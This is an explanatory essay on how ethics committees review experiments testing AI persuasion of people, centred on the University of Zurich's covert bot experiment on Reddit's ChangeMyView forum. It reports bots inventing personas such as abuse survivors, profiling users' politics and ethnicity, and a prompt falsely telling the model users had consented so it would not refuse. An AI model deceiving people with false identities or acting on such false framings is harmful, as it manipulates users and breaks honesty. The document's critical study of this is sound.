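# Ethics review of experiments that test AI persuasion and manipulation on people

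## How research on people is reviewed, and what a persuasive AI changes

Experiments on AI persuasion measure how far an AI system can change what people believe or do. In a typical experiment, a person discusses a political question or a purchase with a chatbot, and researchers compare the person's questionnaire answers from before and after the conversation. Persuasion here means any influence on belief or behaviour; manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's reasoning. Some researchers tell participants exactly what the chatbot is for. Others mislead participants who have agreed beforehand to be misled. A few experiment on people who do not know they are in a study, as one team did in 2024–25 when it posted AI-written arguments on a Reddit forum.

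University researchers normally need an ethics committee's approval before they start research on people. In the United States this committee is called an institutional review board (IRB), and in much of Europe a research ethics committee. Much of the social science these committees review consists of surveys and laboratory tasks with fixed materials, which members can read in full beforehand. A chatbot composes its arguments during the conversation, so members can't read them in advance. Whether review can handle this depends largely on how the rules are worded.

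### What a committee decides, and on what principles

The main US regulation, known as the Common Rule, gives a committee power to approve a study, require changes or refuse it, and to suspend it later if participants suffer unexpected serious harm. *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), the rule's text in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the committee to have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no tie to the institution. To approve a study, the committee must find that the researchers have reduced the risks as far as a sound design allows, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce, and that participants are selected fairly. It also checks the plans for consent and privacy and, where needed, for monitoring the data to keep participants safe.

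The principles behind these findings come from the Belmont Report of 1979, written by a commission that Congress created in 1974. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) provides the full text online as *Read the Belmont Report*. Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves and protecting those who cannot. In practice, this requires informed consent. Beneficence means avoiding harm and weighing risks against benefits. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits from it. As one example of injustice, the commission cited the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left disadvantaged rural Black men without effective treatment for syphilis long after it was generally available.

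The commission recognized that telling participants everything can spoil an experiment, so it accepted incomplete disclosure on three conditions: the study truly needs it, participants face no undisclosed risks that are more than minimal, and the researchers have an adequate plan to debrief participants where appropriate and share the results with them. Inconvenience to the researcher did not justify withholding information. The commission also said that researchers should always answer direct questions about the research truthfully. This is awkward for a study whose chatbot poses as a human, because participants are likely to ask whether it is a bot.

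The commission left two matters close to AI persuasion unresolved. It said it was "impossible to state precisely where justifiable persuasion ends and undue influence begins". The passage is about pressure on people to join a study, but the line is no easier to draw when the pressure is itself the object of study. In a footnote, the commission also declined to set any policy on "social experimentation", because it thought the problems might differ substantially from those of biomedical and behavioural research, and left the subject to a successor body.

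### Whom the Common Rule covers

Federal agencies first published the Common Rule in 1991 and revised it heavily in 2017, with a compliance date of January 2019. *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the revised version as governing research now. An amendment published in the Federal Register in October 2024 made no substantive change.

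The rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A human subject is a living person about whom a researcher obtains information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the researcher obtains, uses or generates. "Intervention" includes manipulating a person's environment for research purposes. If researchers use a chatbot to message a stranger and study the response, the stranger easily meets the definition of a human subject, even without having signed up.

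Although its definitions are broad, the rule binds only research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. It normally doesn't cover a private company that tests a persuasive chatbot on its own users with its own money. Many universities choose to apply the rule more widely than they must, and they could change that policy. The federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) is revising the form on which institutions promise compliance. One purpose, according to OHRP's *February/March Newsletter* (2026), is to clarify how the regulation applies to non-exempt research that HHS conducts or supports. State law can add further protections.

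Some companies have set up review bodies voluntarily. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, lists an ethics programme at Microsoft Research, dating from 2013, and a review committee at Google DeepMind, his own employer, dating from 2019. He also used a language model to annotate the papers from two large AI conferences, NeurIPS and AAAI, between 2021 and 2023. Of the papers that collected data from people, only about a quarter reported independent ethical review (53.6% at NeurIPS and 9.9% at AAAI). Some of the other studies may have been reviewed even though their papers didn't mention it.

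Europe has no single counterpart to the Common Rule for behavioural research. EU law requires ethics review for clinical trials of medicines, but national law, the funder and university policy determine whether a persuasion experiment needs review and who conducts it. The General Data Protection Regulation, which binds companies as well as universities, gives political opinions special protection as personal data. In Europe, a firm that the Common Rule does not cover because it takes no federal money would still have to justify any political profiles it kept of identifiable people.

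### The three US routes

The lightest route is exemption, for studies that fit one of several low-risk categories. The relevant category here is the benign behavioural intervention. A federal advisory committee interpreted each of the category's conditions in a recommendation that HHS (2017) published. The recommendation is not binding, but it is far more concrete than the regulation.

| Condition in the regulation | The advisory committee's reading |
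|---|---|
| The participants are adults | They must also be capable of deciding for themselves |
| They agree beforehand to the intervention and the data collection | Formal consent is unnecessary, but they must know that they are taking part in research |
| The intervention is brief | A few minutes to a few hours, all on one day; data collection can go on for longer |
| It is harmless, painless, not physically invasive and unlikely to have a significant adverse lasting impact | Mild, passing discomfort such as boredom or nerves is acceptable |
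| The researcher has no reason to expect offence or embarrassment | This depends on the participants and the setting |
| The data are spoken or written answers, data entry or audiovisual recordings | Body sensors are out, even a fitness tracker |
| The records do not readily identify people, or disclosure could not damage them, or a committee reviews the privacy safeguards | Any one of these is enough |
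| Participants agree in advance to any deception about the nature or purposes of the research | Researchers should consider a debriefing |

The advisory committee's worked examples show how the conditions apply. In an exempt study, restaurant customers agree to a survey, knowing that the researchers will reveal parts of the study only at the end, and then get a bill with or without a suggested service charge. A study in which students agree to be deceived and are then rejected on a fake dating app is not exempt, because many will feel humiliated even though they consented. A study in which nursing-home patients agree to hear music in their rooms every night for two weeks is also not exempt, because two weeks is not brief, however benign the music. By that reasoning, a study of a chatbot that people consult daily for a month would not be exempt either.

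In expedited review, the committee's chair or one or more experienced members can approve a study without a meeting if it falls into a category on HHS's published list and carries no more than minimal risk. Only the full committee can refuse a study. Other non-exempt studies go to a meeting where a majority of members must be present, including at least one non-scientist. Approval requires the votes of a majority of those present.

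Ethics review depends heavily on whether a study poses minimal risk, meaning that the harm or discomfort researchers anticipate is no more likely and no worse than what people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine physical and psychological tests. This standard is hard to apply to persuasion. Advertisers, campaigners and strangers online try to change people's opinions every day, which suggests that one more persuasive conversation adds little risk. The comparison is weaker if the chatbot is more persuasive than they are, and some tests have found AI systems more persuasive than human experts.

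The same threshold governs research without consent. A committee may waive informed consent only if it finds and documents all of the following:

1. The research involves no more than minimal risk.
2. The researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver.
3. If they use identifiable private information or specimens, they could not practicably do the work without the identifiers.
4. The waiver will not adversely affect the participants' rights and welfare.
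5. Whenever appropriate, participants will receive further pertinent information afterwards.

The third criterion is the newest, and some university guidance, such as Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception*, still lists only the other four.

A committee can also grant an alteration, which lets researchers omit or change particular items in the consent information, such as the purpose of the study. The same five criteria apply, but under an alteration, unlike a waiver, researchers must still meet the general requirements of consent, including the duty to give people the information a reasonable person would want before deciding. That duty makes it harder to justify a cover story that hides a persuasive aim. In this respect, the rules are stricter for researchers who obtain partly misinformed consent than for those who obtain none.

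### Lies, omissions and hidden speakers

In *Experimental methods*, the economist Gneezy defines deception more precisely by distinguishing it from lying. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false. Deception gives the listener a belief that the speaker thinks is false, and a true statement can do this. A man of 58 who tells a stranger that his age is closer to 50 than 40 has not lied, but the stranger will probably think he is in his late forties.

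Researchers running an AI experiment can keep the truth from participants in four different ways. They lie if their chatbot claims to be a retired nurse or cites a statistic that they told it to invent. They leave something out if they never mention that they are comparing two styles of argument. They hide a goal if the chatbot seems to help the user choose but has been instructed to push one option. They hide the speaker's identity if the user takes the chatbot for a person, which can happen without any false statement on a site where people assume that everyone else is human. McKee holds that concealing the nature or goals of AI research conflicts with participants' autonomy and so needs a cogent justification.

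The reverse deception is also common. *The AI behind the curtain* (Collins, 2026) describes experiments in which the "AI" was a set of responses that the researchers had prepared by hand. In another experiment, the researchers told participants that a model was 85% accurate, then showed them predictions that were right 58.3% of the time.

Ethics offices classify these cases differently from economists. Caltech's *Deception & Incomplete Disclosure in Research* (2024) counts leaving out information as a type of deception, but allows it under an exemption without the prior-agreement statement that outright deception requires. The federal wording is stricter, because the agreement it describes covers being "unaware of or misled" about the research. One office could treat a hidden persuasive goal as an omission and another could treat it as outright deception, and that choice determines whether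 participants get any warning.

Experimental economists forbid lying to participants. Vernon Smith and Charles Plott, two founders of the field, established the norm, and its flagship journal does not consider papers that use deception. Smith said his real reason was that deception is immoral. Gneezy finds another argument strongest. Economists pay participants according to their choices, which only works if participants believe the instructions, so a researcher who lies makes it harder for colleagues to run their own experiments. Jamison, Karlan and Schechter, in *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, tested this by deceiving some participants, telling them so, and inviting them back. Deceived participants were significantly less likely to return, and many who did return behaved differently. Other evidence is more mixed, with little sign that the damage spreads through a laboratory's reputation.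 Economists also make an exception for audit studies, in which researchers pose as job applicants or car buyers to detect discrimination. Gneezy would relax the norm, especially for online experiments.

Under the American Psychological Association's standards, which Oregon State University reproduces, psychologists may deceive participants only if the study has significant prospective value and no feasible honest alternative. They may not deceive people about anything likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must also debrief participants, which means explaining the deception as early as is feasible, and no later than the end of data collection, and letting them withdraw their data. If participants were given a false test score, telling them it was false may not convince them, and the researchers may need to demonstrate it.

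AI persuasion studies strain both traditions. Many researchers recruit from online panels whose members take part in one study after another, and Collins points out that economists and computer scientists draw on the same panels, so one team's lies can affect another team's data. The psychologists' standard is to correct the misconceptions researchers know about, but after an open-ended conversation with a chatbot, they may not know which false claims a participant came away believing.

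### Reviewing messages that do not exist yet

The committee receives the questionnaire for a survey experiment, but for a chatbot experiment it may receive little more than the instruction to the model, perhaps a paragraph on what to argue for and what to avoid. It can't review the messages because they do not exist yet. The same instruction produces a different conversation with each participant, and the conversations change again if the company behind the model updates it partway through the study. The regulation requires researchers to report proposed changes to a study promptly and, except in an emergency, to wait for approval before making them, but it does not specify whether a new model version counts as a change.

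Committees have long approved studies that involve improvisation, such as open-ended interviews and experiments with a confederate, somebody who poses as a fellow participant. But a confederate works from a briefing, meets a limited number of people and can stop when one of them gets upset. McKee warns that conversational models may produce toxic language or give professional advice against a participant's interests after appearing helpful and harmless, and that committees may not know how the latest models behave. He recommends testing a model rigorously before participants interact with it and building safety mechanisms into its design.

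The Common Rule allows committees to invite outside experts, who have no vote, and to observe the research or have a third party observe it. A committee could therefore read a few hundred trial conversations before it approves a study and sample live ones afterwards. But these powers are part of committee review, and exempt studies skip nearly all of it. Most short chatbot studies in which participants consent can take the exempt route, so nobody outside the research team has to read a transcript.

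A model can guess someone's age bracket, political leaning and perhaps religion from a page of their comments, then fit its argument to the guess. The rule covers researchers who generate identifiable private information as well as those who collect it. But it describes private information in terms of what people do when they expect no observer and what they share in confidence, such as a medical record. A political leaning inferred from public posts doesn't clearly fit either description.

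One team can now hold thousands of persuasive conversations at modest cost. The definition of minimal risk makes it easy to consider only a single participant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm, which looks negligible for one person, would be expected to harm ten people in ten thousand. The rule also directs committees to disregard the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy, so a member who fears that an experiment will yield a method for mass persuasion is not supposed to count that against it. The Belmont Report was broader and included society at large among those whom research can put at risk. The bar on long-range effects does not cover bystanders to the experiment itself, such as people who read a forum and never post, but the approval criterion mentions only risks to subjects.

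### One study, three versions

Suppose a university team with a federal grant builds a chatbot to argue for a congestion charge, a fee for driving into a city centre. Two thousand adults each talk with it for fifteen minutes. The team measures their opinions of the charge before the conversation, straight after it and a month later, and stores no names.

In the first version, the consent form explains that the chatbot is an AI and will try to persuade people to support the road charge. This study would probably be exempt. The fifteen-minute intervention is brief, and the questionnaire a month later doesn't change that, because the advisory committee applied the time limit only to the intervention. The condition on lasting effects is more doubtful, because the team hopes for a lasting effect and measures again after a month to look for one. The study stays exempt only if a changed opinion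 on road pricing is not a significant adverse impact. That seems right for road pricing, but it would be much less clear for vaccination.

The second version uses authorised deception. In the form, the researchers describe a study of how people use chatbots, and say that they will mislead participants about its purpose and explain afterwards. The chatbot introduces itself as a neutral source of information on transport. The study can still be exempt, and the exemption does not require a debriefing, although the researchers have promised one here. Participants have agreed to be misled about the study's purpose, but the exemption's wording does not make clear whether that agreement also covers any false claims the chatbot makes about congestion charges. If the researchers keep the cover story but drop the warning, the study is no longer exempt, and a committee has to decide whether to allow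 an alteration of consent.

In the third version, the team does not obtain consent. It runs the chatbot through ordinary-looking accounts on the city's public discussion forum and tracks whether the people it argues with change their minds. The exemption for benign interventions requires prior agreement, so it is unavailable. The exemption for observing public behaviour does not apply either, because the team does more than observe. The study therefore needs committee review and a waiver of consent. A single experienced reviewer may be able to grant the waiver if the study fits a category on the HHS list and the risk is minimal. Otherwise, the committee must consider the study at a meeting. In either case, the waiver is unavailable if the reviewers find more than minimal risk.

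The team would next have to show that getting consent is impracticable, which is difficult because the second version answers much the same question with people's agreement. The team would have to argue that volunteers who expect a trick behave differently from forum users. That is a fair scientific point, but the committee would have to decide whether it makes consent impracticable or only makes the results less good. Its members could also disagree about whether people have a right not to be argued with by a machine posing as a neighbour, since the regulation doesn't list the rights it protects. Debriefing would be easy, as the team could send every account a private message.

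A private company with no federal funding could run the third version without putting any of these questions to a committee, unless it had chosen to set one up or another law required review.

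## The covert experiment on Reddit's ChangeMyView forum

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich posted AI-written arguments on a Reddit debating forum without telling its members, its moderators or Reddit. The experiment broadly matched the third version of the congestion-charge study, with ordinary-looking accounts, a public forum and no consent. A university ethics committee had reviewed the plan and advised the team to follow the platform's rules, but the team broke them. Swiss law did not require the team to get the committee's permission.

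### How the bots worked

ChangeMyView is a subreddit, or topic forum on Reddit, with nearly four million members. A member posts an opinion and asks others to argue against it. Every direct reply must challenge some part of the opinion, and a poster who reconsiders after reading a reply awards it a "delta". Deltas are convenient for persuasion researchers because members record their own changes of mind. The team described its method in *Can AI Change Your View?*, an extended abstract it circulated anonymously in 2025.

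The team's software first discarded posts that called for knowledge of anything after 2023, which the models might lack. It then assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions, balancing them by topic and readability:

- In the generic condition, the models received only the post's title and text.
- In the personalised condition, they also received the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. Another model had guessed these from the author's last 100 posts and comments.
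- In the community-aligned condition, the replies came from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the team had trained further on comments that had won deltas in the past.

The generic and personalised replies came from a mix of GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1. For every post, the software produced 16 drafts, and a model judged them in a knockout tournament. A researcher read each comment to make sure it was not harmful. A semi-automated account posted the winning draft after a random delay of between 10 minutes and three hours, centred on 15 minutes. The delay presumably made the accounts look less like bots.

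### What the bots scored

| Condition | Share of comments that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 0.18 | 0.13 to 0.25 |
| Generic | 0.17 | 0.12 to 0.23 |
| Community-aligned | 0.09 | 0.05 to 0.14 |
| Human commenters | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.03 |

The personalised bots won deltas at a higher rate than 99% of the forum's regular commenters, defined as those with at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. Profiling the authors was the most intrusive part of the design, but it made almost no difference. If the conditions were about equal in size, the personalised and generic bots differed by roughly two deltas, which could easily be chance.

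The comparison with humans is less solid than it appears in the table. The team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because it dropped every post that later disappeared from the forum. If posters who were not persuaded deleted their posts more often than those who gave a delta, this exclusion raised the bots' scores. The human baseline was not randomised. It consists of whatever direct replies people chose to write, including hasty ones, while the bots sent the best of 16 drafts. The team did check that the bots' speed did not explain their advantage. A delta records what a poster was willing to concede in a thread, and nobody asked posters a month later whether they still agreed.

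The programmer Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, pointed out that the bots could invent a life story to suit the argument, unlike people who stuck to the truth. The experiment may have shown only that debaters who make up personal experiences, whether human or machine, are more persuasive than those who don't.

Reports of the experiment's size differ because they count different things at different times. The figure of 1,061 posts was reported while the experiment was still running. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives the final total as 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, and the moderators' "about 1,700" is probably the same number rounded. Reddit later let the moderators release an archive, which contains only 1,532 comments, perhaps because some had been deleted. The team set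 up 34 accounts, according to Ho's *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* in the Washington Post. Within two weeks Reddit had shadow-banned 21 of them, so they could still post but other members could not see their comments. The other 13 remained active. The archive covers 33 accounts, so it must include at least 20 of the banned ones, and other members may never have seen some of the comments in it.

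The 137 deltas across all 1,783 comments give a rate of 7.7%, which is still more than double the human baseline but less than half the rate in the personalised and generic conditions. This rate is probably too low because it includes comments that nobody could see, which had no chance of a delta. The 18% figure may be too high.

### Invented people

When the forum's moderators revealed the experiment to members in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), they listed some of the people the bots had claimed to be, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* also describes a bot that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. Another bot argued against a ban on paid surrogacy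 by claiming to have been a surrogate mother.

The study's design allowed the model to invent these identities. Willison reproduces a prompt, which Raphael Wimmer found in a document of prompts planned for the study, that barred the model from lying about facts and real events but added that "you are allowed to make up a persona". On a forum where people offer their own experience as evidence, inventing a persona is hard to separate from lying about facts. For example, whether a surrogate mother was glad to have been one is a fact that bears directly on whether to ban surrogacy.

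The team did not catch the false biographies in its human check because it was screening for harmful content and evidently did not count them as harmful. The screening looks loose even by the team's own standard. The researchers told members that none of the comments advocated harmful positions, but The Decoder found one in which a bot argued that people born with severe disabilities should be killed. The forum's format may be partly responsible, since a bot that must oppose whatever the original poster believes will sometimes have to defend an ugly position.

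404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes another prompt, which instructed the model to infer an author's traits. In it, the researchers told the model that users had given informed consent and donated their data, "so do not worry about ethical implications or privacy concerns". None of the users had consented. The researchers most likely included this claim to stop the model from refusing to profile people. Anyone reviewing the study who read the prompt would have seen that it claimed consent for an experiment designed to run without it.

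Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to label all 1,532 released comments and measure how common the invented identities were. The bot claimed an identity of its own in 657 comments (42.9%) and referred to an identity or group on the other side of the argument in 46.1%. It did at least one of these in 67.2% of comments. Only 3.9% cited formal credentials, while nearly two-thirds appealed to personal experience, all of it false because a language model has no job, ethnicity or past.

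The 42.9% includes comments in which a bot claimed to be a lawyer as well as those in which it claimed to have survived abuse. Jaidka and Ahmed checked a sample of 100 cases for these identity labels and found no systematic errors, but this was a less thorough check than they gave their labels for reasoning biases. The archive doesn't record which condition a comment belonged to, so nobody can tell whether the personalised bots invented more than the others. Even if many comments were mislabelled, the speaker's supposed identity was part of the argument in hundreds of others.

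### From application to complaint

Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that the Ethics Committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed the project in April 2024. The researchers were investigating whether AI could reduce polarisation in "value-based political discourse", and the experiment with chatbots in online forums was one of the project's four studies. The committee called this study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules.

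The team could argue that the experiment only allowed it to tell people afterwards, and that doing so met the advice to inform them "as much as possible." It had no similar argument for the advice on platform rules, because ChangeMyView bans undisclosed AI comments and Reddit bans misleading impersonation.

The team later told the moderators in writing that the university's institutional review board had approved the study, and gave an approval number, 24.04.01. This may have been technically correct. Under its rules of procedure, the *Geschäftsordnung der Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät der Universität Zürich* (2020), the committee can give a positive opinion, a negative one, or a conditional positive one. University spokespeople described the committee's advice as recommendations and did not specify which kind of opinion it had given. The team may have had unconditional approval,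 or it may have had conditional approval and ignored the conditions.

The researchers then changed the design. According to the moderators, the committee had authorised arguments based on values, and the researchers switched to personalised and fine-tuned ones without consulting it first. The researchers had told the moderators about a provision for group applications, which cover several related studies whose details are not yet settled. Under the 2020 rules, a team with a group opinion "should" apply again if it can no longer clearly answer "no" to one of the questions on the faculty's ethics checklist. A move from general arguments to inferring strangers' ethnicity and politics looks like a change a committee would want to review, but the team itself decides whether it needs to apply again.

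The team contacted the moderators in March 2025, after it finished collecting data. It disclosed the experiment, apologised for breaking the rule against AI comments and asked to debrief the forum. A moderator told The Atlantic, in *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (2025), that over the next month the researchers seemed surprised by the hostile reaction and refused the moderators' requests to issue an apology and not to publish.

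The moderators also filed a complaint with the university, asking for an internal review of how the study was approved, a public apology, and a rule that researchers must get moderators' permission before experimenting on a forum's users. The committee's chair replied that the university had investigated carefully and given the principal investigator a formal warning, and that the committee would apply stricter scrutiny in future. The committee had no legal authority to block publication. The university also opposed blocking it, on the grounds that the project "yields important insights" and the risks were minimal.

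The moderators told the forum about the experiment on 26 April. Two days later Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company was preparing formal legal demands against the university and the team, but did not explain what they would be. Reddit banned the accounts used in the experiment. Within days the university announced that the researchers had decided of their own accord not to publish. The decision did not come from the review process, and the university had defended publication only weeks earlier. The researchers have stayed anonymous. One of them told a Zurich colleague, Giovanni Spitale, that they were receiving dozens of death threats.

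### Why the committee's advice did not bind

Swiss law requires ethics approval for some research on people and leaves the rest to universities. The Human Research Act, in force since 2014, covers research into human diseases and the structure and function of the human body. A cantonal ethics committee must approve any project under the Act before it starts. Other projects may go to a university committee or to no committee.

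Whether the Act applies depends on the purpose of the research. The faculty's guide for applicants, the University of Zurich's *Wegleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), gives examples. The Act covers a study that takes saliva samples or one that uses a depression questionnaire to learn about depression. It usually doesn't cover a study that records only behaviour. An experiment on whether a chatbot can change political opinions therefore falls outside the Act, regardless of how many people it involves or how little they know about it. According to the guide, the exact boundary is still unclear for a considerable part of the faculty's research.

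The faculty's own rules set a high ethical standard for research outside the Act. A project must follow the American Psychological Association's code, which limits deception, the Swiss Psychological Society's guidelines, and any others that apply to the discipline. But the rules lack a way to enforce this standard, because they don't give the committee the power to stop a study. If the committee issues a negative opinion, it suggests improvements and the researchers may apply again. A US committee under the Common Rule can refuse a study outright.

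Zurich's approach is not unusual in Switzerland. The University of Lucerne's *Ethics Board* offers optional reviews of social research that needs no cantonal approval, including research in social networks. A university could presumably close the gap itself by requiring researchers to get a favourable opinion before doing such research under its name.

### What has changed since

In April 2025 the university promised to investigate the case and its own review of it, and said the committee intended to coordinate with online communities before future experiments. The university does not appear to have published any findings, and the plan to coordinate with communities is hard to find in the committee's later documents.

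The guide of September 2025 still allows group applications for up to four years. It requires a new application only if a change turns a "no" on the checklist into a "yes", and researchers remain responsible for checking this. A companion document, the University of Zurich's *Tipps zur Erstellung eines Ethik-Antrags* (2025), also calls for a new review if an answer becomes "maybe". It has sections on deception, children, outside survey companies and paid online workers, but not on experiments in online communities. Neither document mentions asking moderators. The committee may be keeping its promise case by case, but an applicant would not learn of it from these documents. The faculty's checklist for spring 2026, the University of Zurich's *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2026), still lets the person responsible for a study decide whether to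 apply at all.

The 2025 guide requires researchers who have collected data covertly to get participants' express written consent before using it. The guide's examples are hidden sound and film recordings. If the rule also covers covert experiments on a forum, the team would have had to write to every Reddit author and discard the data of anyone who refused or didn't answer.

### The researchers' defence

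The team defended the experiment mainly on the grounds of realism. Participants in most earlier experiments were paid to talk with a chatbot and, unlike the targets of a propaganda campaign, knew that researchers were observing them. The researchers told the forum that experiments with consent cannot show how people behave when they are unaware that anybody is trying to persuade them. This is a serious point, and laboratory results do sometimes fail to hold outside the laboratory.

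The reply is that the experiment added little. Christian Tarsney, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Atlantic that the general finding, that AI is more persuasive than most people, matched earlier laboratory results. The moderators noted that OpenAI had tested persuasion on archived posts from the same forum without deceiving anyone. Confirming the finding in a natural setting would have been useful if the measurement had been good, but the non-random baseline, the missing posts and the fake biographies made the experiment a poor test of the question that supposedly justified the secrecy.

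The researchers also argued that the risk was low because people come to ChangeMyView to have their opinions challenged, a human had read every comment, and the bots' 10 to 15 posts a day were negligible beside the forum's 7,000. The small share of posts is relevant to the forum as a whole, but it doesn't reduce the risk to a rape survivor who confided in a bot posing as another survivor. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, argues that manipulating people through deception and without consent is not "low risk", and that members' reactions showed that it had caused harm.

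The researchers maintained that they had honoured the spirit of the forum's ban on bots because a human reviewed and posted each comment. This was their weakest argument. Members wanted to know whether they were talking to a person, and the memories the AI invented were still false after a human approved them.

Some people were more sympathetic to the researchers' appeal to public value. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told Ho that high social value can justify deception in research, but stressed the importance of engaging with communities when planning a study. Even Logan MacGregor, a moderator who felt violated by the experiment, thought the researchers meant well and were right about the challenge AI poses, but wrong in how they went about it.

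The moderators and the university also disagreed about publication. The moderators wanted the findings withheld as a deterrent, because publishing them would reward the team and encourage others. The university thought suppressing them was disproportionate. The abstract stayed in circulation without a full paper, so other researchers can cite the headline numbers but cannot properly check them. Jaidka and Ahmed have used the bots' comments in their own study, which they treated as exempt from review because it analyses public text that no human wrote.

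### Harm to a forum

The experiment could have left the forum worse off even if no poster who received a bot's reply was harmed. Members now have a reason to doubt stories about surviving abuse, and that doubt is most likely to hurt people whose stories are true. Sarah Gilbert, research director of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the community could serve its mission if they didn't.

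Individual consent would not prevent this kind of harm. Even if each author had agreed in advance to debate a disguised bot, everyone else reading the thread would still have seen the same false testimony. A US committee could easily miss this harm because it weighs only the risks to subjects.

Most of the damage to trust came when members found out about the experiment. Researchers who deceive people are supposed to debrief them, so the loss of trust was a foreseeable result of doing the study properly, and the team should have counted it among the study's harms from the beginning. This is true even if the moderators' announcement caused the harm and an undisclosed experiment would have left the forum as it was.

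A reader commenting under Retraction Watch's story made a better objection, that the trust was already misplaced. Propagandists can run the same software, and the researchers noted that no member had ever raised the suspicion that AI was writing the experiment's comments. If ChangeMyView was already full of bots, the experiment exposed a weakness more than it created one. Such a weakness is a good reason to warn the forum, but the team could have done so without posting 1,783 deceptive comments. We don't know how much lasting damage the forum suffered. The evidence is what members and researchers said in the first weeks, and nobody seems to have measured whether people posted less or awarded fewer deltas afterwards.

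Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, would have treated the moderators as the community's authority. In *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (Horizons, 2025), Hurst compares the forum to a school, where researchers ask the administration before they approach anyone. The rule of asking a community's authority first was originally meant for rural communities. Following it on Reddit would have ended the project, since the moderators have said they would have declined. Such a veto has a real drawback, because a forum's gatekeepers could also use it to avoid unwelcome scrutiny. But headteachers have the same power, and researchers still manage to study schools. ChangeMyView's moderators had helped more than a dozen research teams before this one.

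### Could a US committee have waived consent?

As far as anyone has reported, the Common Rule did not apply to this study, but its five criteria for waiving consent are a useful test of the design.

The plan and the experiment differ most on the criterion of minimal risk. A committee could reasonably have accepted a bot that offers general arguments about teachers' pay to people who asked for arguments, because it adds little to the ordinary risks of using Reddit. Hurst, who would have asked about minimal risk first, thought that posing as a trauma therapist probably meant the study was no longer low-risk, because people do not share traumatic events in everyday life. She also admitted that she might not have foreseen such a persona. A committee could have foreseen it by asking for the prompts, if the team had written them by then, because the prompts allowed the bot to invent a persona.

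The researchers' strongest argument for waiving consent is practicability, because asking people first would ruin an experiment on how they respond when they suspect nothing. A committee could answer that the team might have recruited members who agreed to encounter disguised bots at some point in the following months, without knowing when. This authorised deception would have made the experiment less realistic without removing the realism entirely. Not telling the moderators is harder to defend, since they could have known without spoiling the experiment. But the practicability criterion concerns only participants' consent, so a US committee applying it literally would have had no reason to ask about moderators.

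The team could argue that the third criterion, a real need for any identifiable private information, does not apply, because the posts were public and the people who wrote them used pseudonyms. If it does apply, the generic condition weakens the team's case, because its bots, which used no profiles, did about as well as the personalised ones. The personalised condition, however, required profiles. A committee would have had to decide whether comparing the two conditions justified profiling people, and in April 2024 it could not have known that profiling would add so little.

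The waiver must also not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare, and the design probably fails this requirement. ChangeMyView's members had joined a forum whose rules banned using undisclosed AI on them, and the experiment depended on breaking those rules. The ban gave members a specific protection, even though people have no general right to be spared bad arguments. The Zurich committee recognized the problem and advised full compliance with the rules. An American committee with the same misgivings could have refused the waiver.

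The last criterion, giving participants further information afterwards, was the easiest to meet. The team planned a disclosure from the start and contacted the moderators when data collection ended. It could also have offered to delete each author's data, which Hurst considers part of a proper debriefing.

A US committee might still have approved the April 2024 version, which used value-based arguments and no profiles. It would then have had a second chance to object, because the team would have needed its approval to switch to personalised arguments.

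## Live experiments on other platforms: counter-speech bots, test phishing and a support service

Social scientists discussed experiments like the Zurich team's years before that team began. *Bots as Virtual Confederates* (Krafft, Macy and Pentland, 2016) explains how bots could replace human confederates in psychology experiments. Since then, researchers have sent AI-written replies to people who posted hate speech and AI-written phishing emails to retired people, and a support service has offered AI-written comfort to people in distress. Ethics committees approved some of these tests, but one never went to a committee.

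### What the 2016 analysis foresaw

In a famous series of experiments, Solomon Asch had human confederates follow a script and give wrong answers to see whether the one real participant would go along with them. Krafft and colleagues argued that bots could play this role with thousands of people over long periods, and that researchers could randomly assign the bots traits such as gender or personality. They had simple bots in mind, such as one that upvotes random posts on Reddit.

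Krafft and colleagues expected consent to be a problem, because a bot's posts are public and the researcher can't control who sees them. Messaging people to ask permission might bother them more than the experiment itself. Many such studies would therefore need a waiver of consent, so they would have to pose minimal risk. They also expected deception to be a problem. Even a bot that upvotes at random misleads people, because its upvotes suggest preferences it doesn't have. If a bot repeats a person's post about events in their life, the repeated post is a lie. The ChangeMyView bots' invented biographies were a much greater deception.

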